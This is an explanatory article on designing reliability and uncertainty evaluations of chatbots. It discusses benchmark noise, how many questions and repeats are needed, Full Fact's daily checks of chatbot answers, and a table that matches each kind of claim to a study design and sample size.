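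In one study, researchers took random samples of different sizes from several tests. All the tests improved as questions were added, up to about 1,000, but some improved little beyond that. The largest test, with about 30,000 questions written by a language model, had more noise than 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Using only the best 16 subjects from MMLU also gave better predictions than using the whole test. Subjects with many labelling errors tended to have a low ratio of signal to noise, which suggests that checking questions can be more useful than adding them.

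### What a small set does well

With a small set of questions, people can read every answer closely, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact did for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The topics ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent, open about their sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions.

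The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. One chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. A judge that only compared each answer with a short reference could easily overlook a missing caveat about Scotland, but a fact checker would notice it and could explain why it matters.

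Daily repeats are also good at finding occasional failures. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, and 70 attempts, one a day for ten weeks, have a 97% chance. The set of questions can also be small if the fault is common. If a fault affects one question in ten, 22 random questions have a 90% chance of including at least one that it affects.

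The same design is much weaker for estimating rates. Full Fact chose questions of public importance, so the share with errors doesn't apply to questions in general. Even a random set of 22 would leave the wide intervals shown earlier. Answers could also change from one day to the next because of a model update or new search results, so those collected over ten weeks may not all come from one distribution.

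In a related trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models said an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Each error is solid evidence that chatbots make such mistakes, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of answers Full Fact checked.

Claims that a model is *always* right need the most repeats. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and that the leading model scores 92.4%. Any such score depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time on every question would pass 90% of the questions if it had to be right ten times in a row, but only 37% if it had to be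 right a hundred times in a row. A researcher would need about 300 right answers in a row on a single question to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

### Matching the design to the claim

The numbers below are calculated from the variances and error rates in the examples above, so a real study should use values from a pilot instead. The claims about groups of questions, except the one about a fixed set, assume that the questions are a random sample.

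| Claim | Design | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The model can make this mistake | Save the full reply and check it by hand | One question, one wrong answer |
| The model almost never gets this question wrong | Repeat the same request under fixed settings | 300 right answers in a row, to rule out an error rate above 1% |
| The model's answers to these particular questions vary this much | Use a fixed set and an error bar for repeats only | 20 questions with 10 answers each, for a standard error of 0.09 nats |
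| The model's answers to questions of this kind vary this much | Sample the questions at random and check the plug-in bias separately | 200 questions with 10 answers each, for a standard error of 0.06 nats |
| This share of questions gets inconsistent answers | Use the same number of repeats for every question and a Wilson interval | 220 questions, for an interval of about 6 to 14% |
| One model's answers vary more than another's | Give both models the same questions and analyse the differences | 190 questions, for a difference of 0.2 nats |
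| Two settings give the same average variety | Declare a margin in advance and test against it | 210 questions, for a margin of 0.2 nats |
| An uncertainty score detects errors | Count the wrong answers as well as the questions | 1,000 questions with 150 errors, for a standard error of 0.02 in AUROC |
| One uncertainty score detects errors better than another | Compare both scores on the same answers | 1,800 questions with 270 errors, for a difference of 0.05 in AUROC |
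| The model's confidence is well calibrated | Compare the ECE with simulated results from perfect calibration | 1,000 answers in ten bins, where chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.03 |
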